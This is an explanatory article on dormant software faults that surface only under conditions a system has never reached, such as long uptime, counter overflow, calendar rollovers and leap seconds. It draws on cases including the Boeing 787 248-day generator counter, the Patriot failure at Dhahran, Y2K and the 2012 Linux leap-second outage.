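# Dormant failures that appear only in conditions a system has never reached

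## What a dormant failure is, and the aircraft counter that runs out after 248 days

A dormant fault is a defect in a system's code or design that has had no visible effect because the condition that would trigger it has not yet occurred. The system may work for years, then fail when it runs longer or holds more than it ever has, or when someone switches it to a mode nobody has used before. If many copies are running side by side, they may all fail together. People also call this a "dormant failure", though strictly the fault lies dormant and the failure is the moment when it shows.

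One of the clearest examples is in the electrical system of the Boeing 787, an airliner in service since 2011. Four main generator control units (GCUs) manage the generators on its engines. On 1 May 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published an airworthiness directive in the Federal Register about a software counter in these units. After 248 days of continuous power, the counter overflows, meaning it exceeds the largest value its storage can hold, and the unit goes into failsafe mode. If all four main units started up at the same time, they go into failsafe mode together, and the aircraft loses all its alternating-current power "regardless of flight phase". The FAA warned that this could result in loss of control of the airplane, and it put the directive into force without the usual prior round of public comment.

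Boeing had found the fault in laboratory testing. *Boeing 787 Power Issue to Receive Software Fix* (Avionics Today, 2015) quotes a company spokesman as saying that it appeared only after eight months of continuous power, "which would be highly unusual" for an aircraft in service. Maintenance records showed that every 787 then flying had been switched off and on at least once.

As a first remedy, the directive told operators to power the aircraft down deliberately at least once every 120 days. This took one work-hour, or $85, for each of the 28 affected aircraft on the US register. An operator that missed one power-down would still have about eight days left at day 240 to do the next. Boeing issued its first service bulletin for new software in December 2015, and in August 2017 the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, gave notice of a rule that would require it. The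 final rule, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), covered 55 US aircraft and gave operators twelve months from 20 November 2018 to install the software in all six units, after which the power-downs could end. So for nearly four years after the bulletin, an aircraft could legally fly with the defect as long as it was powered down on schedule.

### The arithmetic

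A computer stores a whole number in a fixed set of bits (binary digits), and 32 bits can form 2^32 different patterns. If the number is signed, meaning it can be negative, half of those patterns represent negative values, and the largest positive value is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. On ordinary hardware, adding one to that value changes it to −2,147,483,648.

Suppose a counter of this kind starts from zero at power-up and advances every hundredth of a second. It overflows on tick number 2^31:

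2^31 ÷ 100 = 21,474,836 seconds

21,474,836 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = 248.55 days

That is 248 days, 13 hours and about 14 minutes. The match with the FAA's figure is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the hundredth-of-a-second tick is still inferred from the number 248. The directive gives neither the length of the tick nor the width of the counter, and an unsigned 32-bit counter (one with no negative values) that advanced 200 times a second would run out after the same time.

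The directive also doesn't explain how an overflow leads to failsafe mode. One guess is that the software checks that each clock reading is later than the last. At the overflow, the reading would jump back by 497 days and fail the check, and a unit designed to enter failsafe mode when its readings make no sense would do so.

The same sum gives the lifetime of any counter:

| Counter | Tick | Runs out after |
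|---|---|---|
| Signed 32-bit | 1 millisecond | 24.9 days |
| Unsigned 32-bit | 1 millisecond | 49.7 days |
| Signed 32-bit | 10 milliseconds | 248.55 days |
| Unsigned 32-bit | 10 milliseconds | 497.1 days |
| Signed 32-bit | 1 second | 68 years |
| Signed 64-bit | 10 milliseconds | 2.9 billion years |

Several of these intervals are awkward ones. They are longer than most test campaigns and much shorter than the working life of an aircraft.

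### Fault, trigger, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, and an error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service. A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise.

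In the 787, the fault is a counter too small for the time it might have to measure, along with code that cannot handle the counter's overflow. The trigger, meaning the input, state, date or event that turns a dormant fault into a failure, is the tick that takes the counter past its maximum. The error is the nonsensical value the counter then holds, and the failure is the unit's entry into failsafe mode. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a component's failure is itself a fault in the larger system that contains it, which is how an overflow in one unit becomes a problem for the pilots.

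The power-downs, in these terms, removed the trigger and left the fault alone. The new software removed the fault.

An operating regime is a range of conditions (running time, load, date, mode, type of input) within which people have observed a system's behaviour. In early 2015, the 787 fleet's regime covered running times only up to the longest that any aircraft had gone without a power-down. Flying more aircraft for more hours did not extend it, because every power-down reset the counter.

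A reachable state is a combination of stored values that some sequence of events can produce from the system's starting point. Memory could hold many combinations that no sequence of events produces, and a fault that needs one of those is harmless. The counter reaches its maximum if the power stays on for 248 days, so never having seen a state is weak evidence that the system can't reach it.

Programmers often forget two kinds of reachable state, saturated states and empty states. In a saturated state, a counter, table, buffer or limit is at or past its maximum, as the GCU's counter is on day 248. In an empty state, a field, list, queue or record that normally holds something holds nothing. The 787 case doesn't involve an empty state, but a program that reads the latest entry in a maintenance log would reach one the first time it ran on an aircraft whose log had no entries.

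### Why four units were no safer than one

Engineers install several units where one would do because they expect the units to fail independently. If each of four units has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in some period, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all four is one in a trillion. But four GCUs that run the same code and started together always hold the same count, so when one overflows, the other three are certain to overflow too, and the four protect the aircraft from this fault no better than one would.

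Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, point out that running identical copies of software on identical inputs gives no protection against a fault in that software. They use "common mode failure" to mean an event that defeats the independence a redundant system was designed to rely on. In one of their examples, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost together as it touched down in Taipei in June 2020. This disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the crew braked manually, stopping about 30 feet short of the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without any other report of the problem. In another example, all the computers on a military aircraft failed and restarted as it passed through Mach 1, and the pilot did not notice. Dozens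 of these aircraft were already in operational use, and the fault was discovered only because a weapons test happened to need extensive telemetry.

The best-known example is the European rocket Ariane 5. It broke up about 40 seconds into its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, after the failure of its two inertial reference systems, the units that track a rocket's attitude and motion. The two units had identical hardware and software. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's statement on the inquiry, describes the failures as simultaneous. Extracts from the inquiry report hosted by Universität Bielefeld put them about 0.05 seconds apart, with the backup failing first.

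In both the rocket and the 787, each unit took itself out of service when it met a value it could not handle, as its designers intended. This is sensible when there are several units, since a silent unit does less harm than one that sends out nonsense. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A single GCU in failsafe mode may well meet that standard, but four at once do not. No unit can detect from its own state that the other three are about to shut down too.

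The FAA's warning applied only if the four units had been started together. If operators had started them on different days, the units would have failed on different days, and the first loss would have served as a warning. Ashmore and colleagues call this kind of measure data diversity, which means running the same software with different inputs. They think its benefit is limited because sensors on one aircraft all measure much the same world. But a clock's starting point is an input that operators can vary freely, so the measure would have been unusually effective against this fault.

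The more expensive measure is design diversity, in which separate teams write separate programs for the same task. Avižienis and colleagues hold that it is needed for faults that recur reliably under the same conditions, while identical channels are enough for random hardware failures. The evidence on how much it helps is mixed. Ashmore and colleagues describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements. All the programs passed acceptance tests, but heavier testing found more shared faults than would be expected if the programs failed independently, though the programmers were students rather than avionics engineers working under a strict process. Design diversity also doesn't protect against mistakes in the requirements. If a specification told every team to keep time in 32 bits, the counters in four separately written programs could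 all run out on the same day.

### Four ways into new conditions

A system can move outside the range in which people have observed it by running longer, handling a larger quantity, reaching a new date, or entering a mode or combination of conditions for the first time. These four changes have different causes, and an operator can do different things about each.

A system can reach a running-time limit without any triggering event, because the time accumulates even when the system is idle. Copies started together will reach it at the same time. Restarting a system resets its running time, so the FAA could manage the 787 fault by requiring operators to switch the power off periodically.

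Restarting a system does not prevent a failure triggered by a date. Every copy reaches the date at the same moment, regardless of when it was switched on. The satellite navigation system GPS numbers its weeks from 0 to 1,023 and then starts again, and on 22 August 1999 the count returned to zero for all its users at once. However, anyone can use a calendar to predict when such a date will arrive.

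Quantities grow with use, or jump when people put old software to a new purpose. Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's inertial reference system almost unchanged. The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a signed 16-bit number, whose maximum is 32,767, and on Ariane 5 the value was too large to fit. This was also an overflow, but the passage of time would never have caused it on Ariane 4, which could have flown for decades within the limit.

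Modes and combinations are the hardest to list in advance. A system with 30 independent on/off settings has 2^30 combinations, more than a billion, and will run in very few of them. Avižienis and colleagues write that most of the faults left in large and complex software have triggers that depend on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests. A failure at NATS, the British air traffic control provider, fits this description. Recent changes had exposed a latent fault in its flight server, and an action then triggered it. The primary server shut down, and so did the secondary, which ran identical software. Ashmore and colleagues say the failure affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

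### Neither wear nor sabotage

A counter that stops an aircraft's generators after eight months fails differently from a worn part, although the two can look alike. Parts wear at different rates, so their failures are scattered over time. Inspection can often catch wear early, and a new part is better than an old one. A generator control unit (GCU) straight from the factory has the same fault as one that has flown for years, and the counters in both run out after the same number of ticks. Fitting a spare only restarts the count.

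Software can also deteriorate, in a sense. Avižienis and colleagues use "software aging" for errors that build up as a program runs, such as memory it claims and never releases, or rounding errors that add up. An operator can watch free memory shrink and restart in time. Operators of the 787 had no such warning unless they already knew to check the counter, because if the overflow explanation is right, every reading before the overflow was correct.

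A fault like this is repeatable. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) gives the engineers' nickname for a fault that recurs whenever the same well-defined conditions do, which is a Bohrbug, after Niels Bohr's deterministic model of the atom. A Mandelbug, named after the Mandelbrot set, has causes so complex that it seems to occur at random. Among 520 software faults from 18 space missions of NASA and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 61.4% were clearly Bohrbugs and 36.5% were Mandelbugs. These figures are slightly at odds with the view of Avižienis and colleagues that most leftover faults are hard to reproduce, although they were describing faults that remain in large systems after testing. A repeatable fault can still be hard to find, as the 787 failure was, because it takes eight months to reproduce.

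Deliberately planted triggers work in much the same way. A timing bomb is code written to do harm on a chosen date or after a chosen delay, and Avižienis and colleagues class it with malicious faults because of its author's purpose. A saboteur can make a trigger hard to find by choosing one that no tester would think of, such as a particular string of twenty characters. If the usual explanation is right, the 248.55-day limit was an unintended result of two ordinary design decisions, the width of a number and the length of a tick, and anyone who knew both could have calculated it before the first aircraft flew.

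## Case reports of failures after long running

Boeing found the 787's fault in a laboratory, but operators of other systems have discovered such limits when their systems failed in use. One of the deadliest cases involved a Patriot air defence battery in the 1991 Gulf War.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit covering the area, did not fire at it. The battery's computer had been running continuously for over 100 hours. The fullest account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. GAO staff examined the relevant machine instructions and checked the Army's correction.

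When a Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and processes only that part of the radar beam, known as the range gate. The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer finds nothing there and the battery does not engage.

The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so the software had to multiply by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers (its working storage for arithmetic) held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 100 hours the error comes to:

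360,000 seconds ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.3433 seconds

This agrees with GAO's own figure. GAO also calculated how far the error would move the range gate:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After the Patriot had run for about 20 hours, the Scud was outside its range gate. GAO's distances imply a missile moving at 2,000 metres a second, but elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour. At that speed, the gate's shift after 100 hours would be nearer 575 metres, which is still far too much to keep the Scud inside it.

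Skeel noticed that this explanation is incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and two readings from the same slow clock have almost the same error, so the error should cancel when the software subtracts one from the other. According to Skeel, it stopped cancelling when programmers adapted the 20-year-old code to fast ballistic missiles. They added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but about half a dozen places in the program needed it and they missed some. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one. If he is right, the inexact 0.1 was almost harmless before this partial fix. GAO does not describe the change and Skeel does not name a source for it, but it would explain why the error did not cancel, which GAO's account does not.

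The Army had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at about Mach 5. By GAO's figures, four hours of running would have shifted the gate by about 27 metres, even against a Scud.

On 11 February, two weeks before the failure, the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 consecutive hours of running. Project officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 percent. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 percent after 8 × 50 ÷ 20, or 20 hours. Nobody in the Army did this calculation at the time. Officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users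 were not running their systems for 8 hours or more.

They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. Switching the computer off and on, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset its clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on internal Army documents, reports that the tape carrying it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates may be right, since the tape still had to travel within the country. According to the same documents, the correction had seemed unimportant because "no prior related tracking problems had been seen". But Patriots had not faced Scuds or run for days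 on end before the Gulf War, so their good record was little evidence of how they would perform under either condition.

The warning existed only because Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. US commanders also had recorders but feared that using them might shut the system down. Army investigators concluded that they would never know for sure why Alpha Battery failed, but that the software problem was the most likely explanation. An accurate clock might not have saved the barracks anyway, since Skeel notes that critics seriously doubted Patriots could hit Scuds at all. The project office has since run an endurance test to look for other effects of long running.

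### Two more limits in airliners

In March 2020 the FAA ordered operators, for a second reason, to switch the 787's power off and on repeatedly. After 51 days of continuous power, the aircraft's common core system could lose its stale-data monitoring, the function that checks whether messages on the internal network are too old to use. That network carries airspeed, altitude, attitude and engine data. If one of the network's switches then failed, the pilots' displays could show old values as current. The FAA listed possible consequences that include wrong airspeed on both pilots' displays, with no failure message and no stall or overspeed warning.

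This kind of dormant failure is dangerous because it disables a safeguard. On day 51 the crew might not notice that they were flying without the check, and would find out only if something else broke.

The power-downs that kept the 248-day counter from running out did not prevent the 51-day problem, because an operator could perform them every 120 days and still pass day 51 each time. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) put the worldwide fleet at 961 aircraft and confirmed that no existing rule required a power cycle every 51 days or less. Boeing had reported the problem, but the FAA does not explain how Boeing found it or what caused it. The notification also equates 51 days with 1,000 hours, which is less than 42 days. A 32-bit count of milliseconds, the obvious guess at the cause, doesn't match the 51-day limit either, because it would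 run out after 49.7 days.

Operators of the Airbus A350 reported that some avionics systems had lost communication with the aircraft's network. Analysis showed that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power, a little over six days. The effects ranged from a loss of redundancy to the complete loss of a function. In *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129* (2017), the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) required operators to restart each aircraft on the ground at least once every 149 hours to reset what it called an "internal timer".

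The 149-hour limit may be the point at which a counter runs out. An unsigned 32-bit counter that advanced 8,000 times a second would do so after 149.1 hours, though EASA gives neither the timer's size nor its rate. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1* (2018), which took effect in July 2019, allowed operators who installed new software to stop the restarts. The agency also applied the 149-hour finding to the larger A380. EASA's *AD 2017-0209R1* attributes that action to events on "an Airbus aeroplane", so experience with one type seems to have exposed a fault in another.

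### Drives and desktop computers

Restarting a system doesn't prevent a failure if the count that triggers it never resets to zero. In November 2019, a supplier told the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) that certain solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, or 3 years, 270 days and 8 hours. A drive keeps its total of power-on hours when it is switched off, so switching it off only delays the failure. To prevent it, owners had to install new firmware, the software built into the drive, before the drive reached that total. StorageReview's *HPE Announces Critical Firmware Update for Specific SAS SSDs* reported that neither a failed drive nor its data could be recovered, and warned that drives put into service together would probably fail together. In that case, the usual protection of keeping spare copies of data on several drives would not work.

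HPE's limit of 32,768 hours equals 2^15, the first number too large for a signed 16-bit counter. HPE does not name a counter as the cause, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because HPE gives the limit in hours and the match doesn't depend on guessing how often a counter increments. A second defect, which HPE learned of in February 2020, stopped other drives at 40,000 hours, which is not near a power of two. BugZero, a database of operational defects, lists a third, unrelated HPE notice about drives whose data may become inaccessible at 70,000 hours, almost eight years. Engineers who searched only for counters of standard sizes might therefore miss some of these limits.

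Microsoft confirmed in *Computer Hangs After 49.7 Days* that Windows 95 and Windows 98 could stop responding after running for that long, and attributed the problem to a timing algorithm in one system file. An unsigned 32-bit count of milliseconds wraps around to zero after the same period. Microsoft's patch for Windows 98 dates from June 1999, when Windows 95 had been on sale for nearly four years.

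### The B200 processors

The same pattern has appeared in systems that use NVIDIA's B200, a processor for training and running AI models. Feedbagel's *NVIDIA GPU Driver Issue* summarises the original bug report, which concerned systems with version 570.133.20 of NVIDIA's driver. After about 66 days and 12 hours of uptime, the command that displays the state of the processors hung indefinitely.

Google Cloud, which rents out machines with these processors, says NVIDIA has identified two firmware issues that can interrupt customers' work. It tells customers who see an interruption to check whether the machine has been up for more than 65 days or its logs contain a particular error code, and to reset the processors if either is true. To prevent further interruptions, it recommends a reset at least once every 60 days.

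One user's explanation for the hang is almost certainly wrong. The user blamed a 32-bit clock counter in the driver, which at 750 ticks a second would return to zero after 66.3 days. The arithmetic is correct, but a reviewer replied that the driver supports only 64-bit systems, where this counter has 64 bits and would not overflow, and that the hang did not come from that code anyway.

NVIDIA found the bug in firmware, and its *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists a fix for hangs after more than 60 days. NVIDIA's notes for the related B300 systems describe hangs after "approximately 60+ days" and trace them to the microcode that manages NVLink, the connection between processors. That microcode has a counter that tracks the total time spent processing messages. NVIDIA does not give the counter's size or explain how it causes the hang. If the counter adds up working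 time rather than elapsed time, machines would reach its limit after different numbers of days, which might be why NVIDIA's figure is only approximate.

The user correctly suspected a counter but picked the wrong one. Anyone free to choose both the counter size and the tick rate can match almost any duration to a power of two, so the 149-hour calculation above is also doubtful. The 248-day calculation is better supported because the FAA confirmed that a counter overflows.

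If an operator starts a whole AI training cluster on the same day, its processors will approach the limit at about the same time, and a job that needs all of them can stop when the first one hangs.

### Drift and sudden overflow

The Patriot's range gate was already off by 7 metres after one hour. The error grew linearly, so two measurements could have predicted when the system would fail, and 8 hours of data were enough to predict a limit at 20 hours. An overflow like the 787's can't be predicted this way from the results of a shorter test.

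A gradual error warns only people who measure it. The crew of Alpha Battery had no recorder and, as far as the published accounts show, no sign that anything was wrong. A sudden failure is easy to predict once somebody knows the limit. HPE's tools can read how many hours a drive has run. From the dates when it began shipping the drives, HPE could tell customers in early 2020 that the 40,000-hour defect would not stop any drives before October, except in one product line. HPE could make this forecast only because its supplier had already found the defect.

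### The faults nobody reports

The Windows hang was present in tens of millions of copies, according to a New York Times piece that Linux Today excerpted under the title *Broken Windows Theory*. Its author joked that users had never noticed because their computers always crashed for another reason first. A system that fails frequently never runs long enough to show the faults that take longer to appear, so making it more reliable can reveal them.

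The number of computers that hung at 49.7 days is unknown. Giles reports in *Microsoft confirms Windows may crash after 49.7 days* that Microsoft would not or could not tell reporters how many users the bug affected. Many people whose machines froze presumably restarted them and thought no more about it. Restarting removes the symptom and most of the evidence, which makes these faults especially easy to miss.

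Case reports cannot show how common such faults are, because they cover only limits that somebody reached or that a manufacturer found and disclosed. A counter that runs out after 30 years, in a machine that owners scrap after 20, will never cause a failure to report. Simple counter overflows are probably also overrepresented, since a failure at exactly 32,768 hours points an engineer towards the cause, while one that depends on how busy each machine has been looks random.

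The Patriot and Windows cases had been public for years when the 787 entered service in 2011. They gave Boeing good reason to check every clock and counter on the aircraft, but they did not show which unit had a faulty one. Even after the FAA issued its directive on the 248-day counter, nearly five years passed before it issued one on the 51-day limit, which may have been on the same aircraft all along.

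## Case reports of calendar failures, from Y2K to the leap second

Calendar dates are known in advance, so the failures they trigger are the best evidence of what preparation achieves. Operators of the 787 and the Patriot could not prepare because they did not know their systems had a limit.

### The year 2000

The Y2K problem arose because many early programmers, with little memory to spare, stored a year as its last two digits. The practice continued after memory was no longer scarce. A program that subtracts years to find the age of someone born in 1965 gets 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but in 2000 it gets 0 − 65 = −65. Sorting by date also goes wrong, and a bank card that expires in "00" appears to have expired in 1900.

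Programmers fixed two-digit years in two main ways. The thorough fix was to expand every year to four digits, which meant changing the stored records and every program, form and screen that used them. The cheaper fix was to keep the two digits and interpret them using a pivot year. If the pivot is 20, the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This needs no change to the data, but it only postpones the failure, because the program will read 20 as 1920 even when it stands for 2020.

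Engineers checked the Y2K repairs by setting the clocks of test machines to the last minutes of 1999 and letting them run past midnight. The same test would have missed the 787's fault, because changing a machine's date does not change how long it has been switched on.

In November 1999, the US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the Y2K problem between 1995 and 2001, or roughly $365 per resident. The federal government's own bill was about $8.5 billion. The consultancy Gartner's widely repeated worldwide estimate was rough, ranging from $300 billion to $600 billion. Some of the money went to new systems that their owners would have needed within a few years anyway.

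Some failures still occurred. In the last days of December 1999, about 10,000 British card terminals began to reject payments because their software checked dates several days ahead, which already fell in 2000. On New Year's Eve, the Pentagon could not process data from some reconnaissance satellites for several hours. The website of the US Naval Observatory, which keeps the country's official time, showed the year as 19100 because the program printed "19" followed by the number of years since 1900.

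In the most harmful known case, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. Age is one of the main factors in the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, and more than 150 women received wrong risk assessments. Nothing crashed, and staff did not discover the error until May 2000.

### The dispute over the cost

Because so little went wrong at Y2K, many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Their best evidence is that some countries, including Italy and Russia, started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet had no serious disruption. Many small businesses also did almost nothing to prepare. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

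Programmers who did the work tend to disagree. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote in *Y2038* (2020) that the potential problem was serious and that "a lot of hard work by a lot of unsung programmers" averted a disaster.

The calm New Year in countries such as Italy and Russia doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had fixed anything. Offices there ran many of the same operating systems and commercial packages as American ones, and the makers had already repaired those at other customers' expense. Essential services in some of these countries also depended less on computers.

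Testers could check whether an individual system needed repair without comparing countries. If a payroll program printed nonsense when its clock was set to January 2000, it needed fixing. The sceptics have a better case about the rest of the spending, such as certifying equipment that never used the date. The large record-keeping systems of banks, insurers and pension offices were worth fixing in advance, but waiting was probably a reasonable risk for a small firm with a few desktop computers.

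### Pivot years that ran out in 2020

A program with a pivot of 20 reads "20" as 1920, so this cheap Y2K repair created a new dormant fault that would appear on 1 January 2020. Programmers who chose that pivot in the late 1990s presumably expected their software to be replaced within twenty years. In January 2020, New Scientist reported that bills had gone out dated 1920 and that thousands of cash registers in Poland could not print receipts.

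Parking meters in New York City stopped accepting cards on 1 January 2020. The city's transport department said the payment software had an end date of that day, which the supplier had never updated. The end date may or may not have been part of a Y2K repair, but it caused the same kind of failure. Splunk, which makes software for searching computer logs, found in time that its product recognised two-digit years only up to 19, and sent customers a correction in November 2019. Splunk was founded in 2003, so programmers were still writing this kind of limit after the Y2K scare.

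The pivot repairs for Y2K kept two-digit years and used a cutoff to assign each one to a century. Each team picked its own cutoff and often recorded it only in the code, so the repairs replaced the shared deadline of 2000 with many separate ones. A common Unix convention reads 69 to 99 as 1969 to 1999 and 00 to 68 as 2000 to 2068, so it will misread a two-digit date from 2069 as 1969.

### Leap seconds and the Linux failure of 2012

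Unlike the turn of the century, leap seconds followed no fixed rule, because they depended on how fast the Earth was turning. Atomic clocks count a day as exactly 86,400 seconds, but over the past 20 years the average solar day has been about 0.6 milliseconds longer, according to Explaining Science's *The Quiet Demise of the Leap Second* (2026). Without a correction, clocks would drift away from the Sun. From 1972, timekeepers added a second to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference for civil time, whenever the gap approached 0.9 seconds. The extra second came at the end of June or December, and clocks showed it as 23:59:60.

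Timekeepers have added a leap second 27 times, at irregular intervals and with about six months' notice. Adam Dunford, who keeps New Zealand's atomic clocks, explains in *Tik tock* (Almeida, 2026) that most software assumes a minute has 60 seconds, and that there is no universally adopted way of adding an extra second.

Linux, the operating system on most of the internet's servers, dealt with the extra second by setting its clock back by one. On 30 June 2012 this went badly wrong. A post by a concurrency researcher, *Linux's leap-second deadlocks* (2012), traces the main failure to an earlier repair, and Huston (2012), in *Leaping Seconds*, describes what it did to running programs. It happened in four steps:

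1. In 2007, Linux developers removed one instruction from the leap-second code. It told the system's high-resolution timers that the clock had changed, but running it at that point could freeze the machine.
2. At midnight UTC on 30 June 2012, Linux set its clock back by one second. The timers did not receive the change, so they were now one second ahead of the clock.
3. Programs constantly ask the system to wake them after a fraction of a second. Suppose a program asked at 0.0 seconds to wake at 0.1. The timers already read 1.0, so the system treated the wait as over and woke the program at once.
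4. Many programs respond to the end of a wait by checking for work and then waiting again. They now did this in an endless loop without any pause, and processors ran at 100 percent.

The machines did not recover after the extra second, because their timers were still ahead. The common fix was to set the clock to the time it already showed, which made Linux run the instruction it had skipped.

Reddit was inaccessible for 30 to 40 minutes, according to engineers at Meta. The failure also crashed servers at Amadeus, which supplies airlines with booking and management systems, and disrupted Qantas on a Sunday morning in Australia. Huston lists LinkedIn, Foursquare, Yelp and Opera among the other companies affected.

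This code ran only at leap seconds. There was just one between the 2007 repair and the 2012 failure, at the end of 2008, so the changed code had at most one real trial in five years. Some machines froze then, but for another reason. Linux tried to log that it was inserting a leap second, and under heavy load the logging needed a lock that the leap-second code already held. *Linux's leap-second deadlocks* counts five separate bugs in or around this small piece of code, one of them still unexplained the day after the 2012 failure, and attributes the number to how rarely the code runs.

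Anyone could have tested the code by announcing a fake leap second to a spare machine. The faulty version kept running past midnight and then showed the correct time, so to find the fault, a tester would also have had to run ordinary programs on the machine and notice the high processor load.

### Cloudflare, and spreading the second out

The next widely reported failure occurred in an application rather than the operating system. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies, runs servers that translate site names into network addresses. Some of those servers failed at the leap second that ended 2016. Meta's engineers attribute the failures to the assumption that time cannot go backward.

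Programs often measure how long a task took by reading the clock before and after it and subtracting. If the system sets its clock back by one second during a 0.01-second task, the result is −0.99 seconds. Cloudflare's software passed a value calculated from such times to a function that picks a random number below a given maximum. The function could not accept a negative maximum and stopped the program.

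One remedy is to measure durations with a monotonic clock, which only counts upward and is unaffected by corrections to the date. Go, the programming language Cloudflare had used, now does this in most cases. A monotonic clock usually counts from when the machine starts, so its counter can overflow if it has too few bits, as the 787's did.

Google chose to hide the leap second from its software. In 2005, its engineers noticed that some of their clustered systems stopped accepting work during a leap second. In 2008, they began to "smear" it, slowing their clocks slightly over a long period so that no program had to handle an extra second. For the 2016 leap second, the smear lasted 20 hours, from 2 pm to 10 am UTC. This made each second about 14 millionths of a second longer, a smaller change than the corrections that networked clocks make all the time.

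Smearing works, but as Huston points out, it leaves any remaining bugs in the leap-second code unexercised. The 787's scheduled power-downs have the same drawback. Companies also smear on different schedules. Meta smears over 17 hours starting at midnight, while other companies start at noon the day before and take 24 hours. At midnight on 31 December 2016, a clock on Google's schedule was half a second away from one that had not yet begun to smear. Meta's engineers also warn that restarting a time server mid-smear can spread the wrong time to other machines and cause an outage.

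### The negative leap second

All 27 leap seconds added time. The rules also allowed timekeepers to remove a second, which would have taken clocks from 23:59:58 straight to 00:00:00, but they have never done so. The Linux code of 2012 had a branch for removing a second, but no real event had caused it to run.

For decades there was little reason to worry about a negative leap second, because the Earth was slowing down. Then it sped up, and between 2021 and 2025 the average day was shorter than 24 hours. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which computes UTC, reported in *Recent insights into the Earth rotation rate unveil possible consequences* (2024) that specialists were anticipating a possible negative leap second for the first time. Melting polar ice might delay it, because water moving from the poles towards the equator slows the Earth's spin.

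In March 2025, experts at a joint workshop of the BIPM and the international Earth rotation service estimated a 25 to 30 percent chance of a negative leap second before 2035, and thought another positive one about as likely or slightly more so. Dimarcq and Tavella (2025) collected answers from around the world about what a negative leap second might do in *Report from the CCTF*, a presentation for the committee that advises on time standards. European timekeepers found no evidence that commercial equipment was fully prepared. The Asia-Pacific group thought that equipment that was cheap or more than ten years old might not handle one correctly. Tavella, who directs the BIPM's time department, told Scientific American that users considered even a 10 percent risk too high (*International timekeepers to vote on changing the leap second*).

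Popular Science's *We might soon lose a full second of our lives*, however, suggested that a negative leap second "probably won't be that bad". One technical reason to agree is that the failures of 2012 and 2016 happened when clocks went back, whereas a negative leap second would move them forward, which software often encounters when a computer corrects a slow clock. But a task scheduled for exactly 23:59:59 might never run. The bugs of 2012 were also in the code that carried out the adjustment, so a forward jump could expose mistakes there too. Past leap seconds can't settle the question, because none of them used the code for a negative one.

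A laboratory can test one machine by feeding it a false announcement, but testing power grids, telephone networks and stock exchanges together is much harder. Dimarcq and Tavella conclude that comprehensive tests are not possible. They put the cost of preventive action at hundreds of billions, without naming a currency, which would make it comparable to Y2K. Everyone in the 1990s knew that 2000 would come, but in this case owners would have had to spend the money preparing for an event that would probably not happen, with only six months' notice if it did.

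### The decision to stop

Timekeepers had already agreed in 2022 that, by 2035 at the latest, UTC would be allowed to drift further from the Earth's rotation. BIPM's *Resolution 4* specified only that the new limit should keep UTC continuous for at least a century. But 2035 seemed too late because a negative leap second might be needed before then. In March 2026, the CIPM (2026), the committee that supervises the BIPM, endorsed a draft that would bring the change forward to 20 May 2027.

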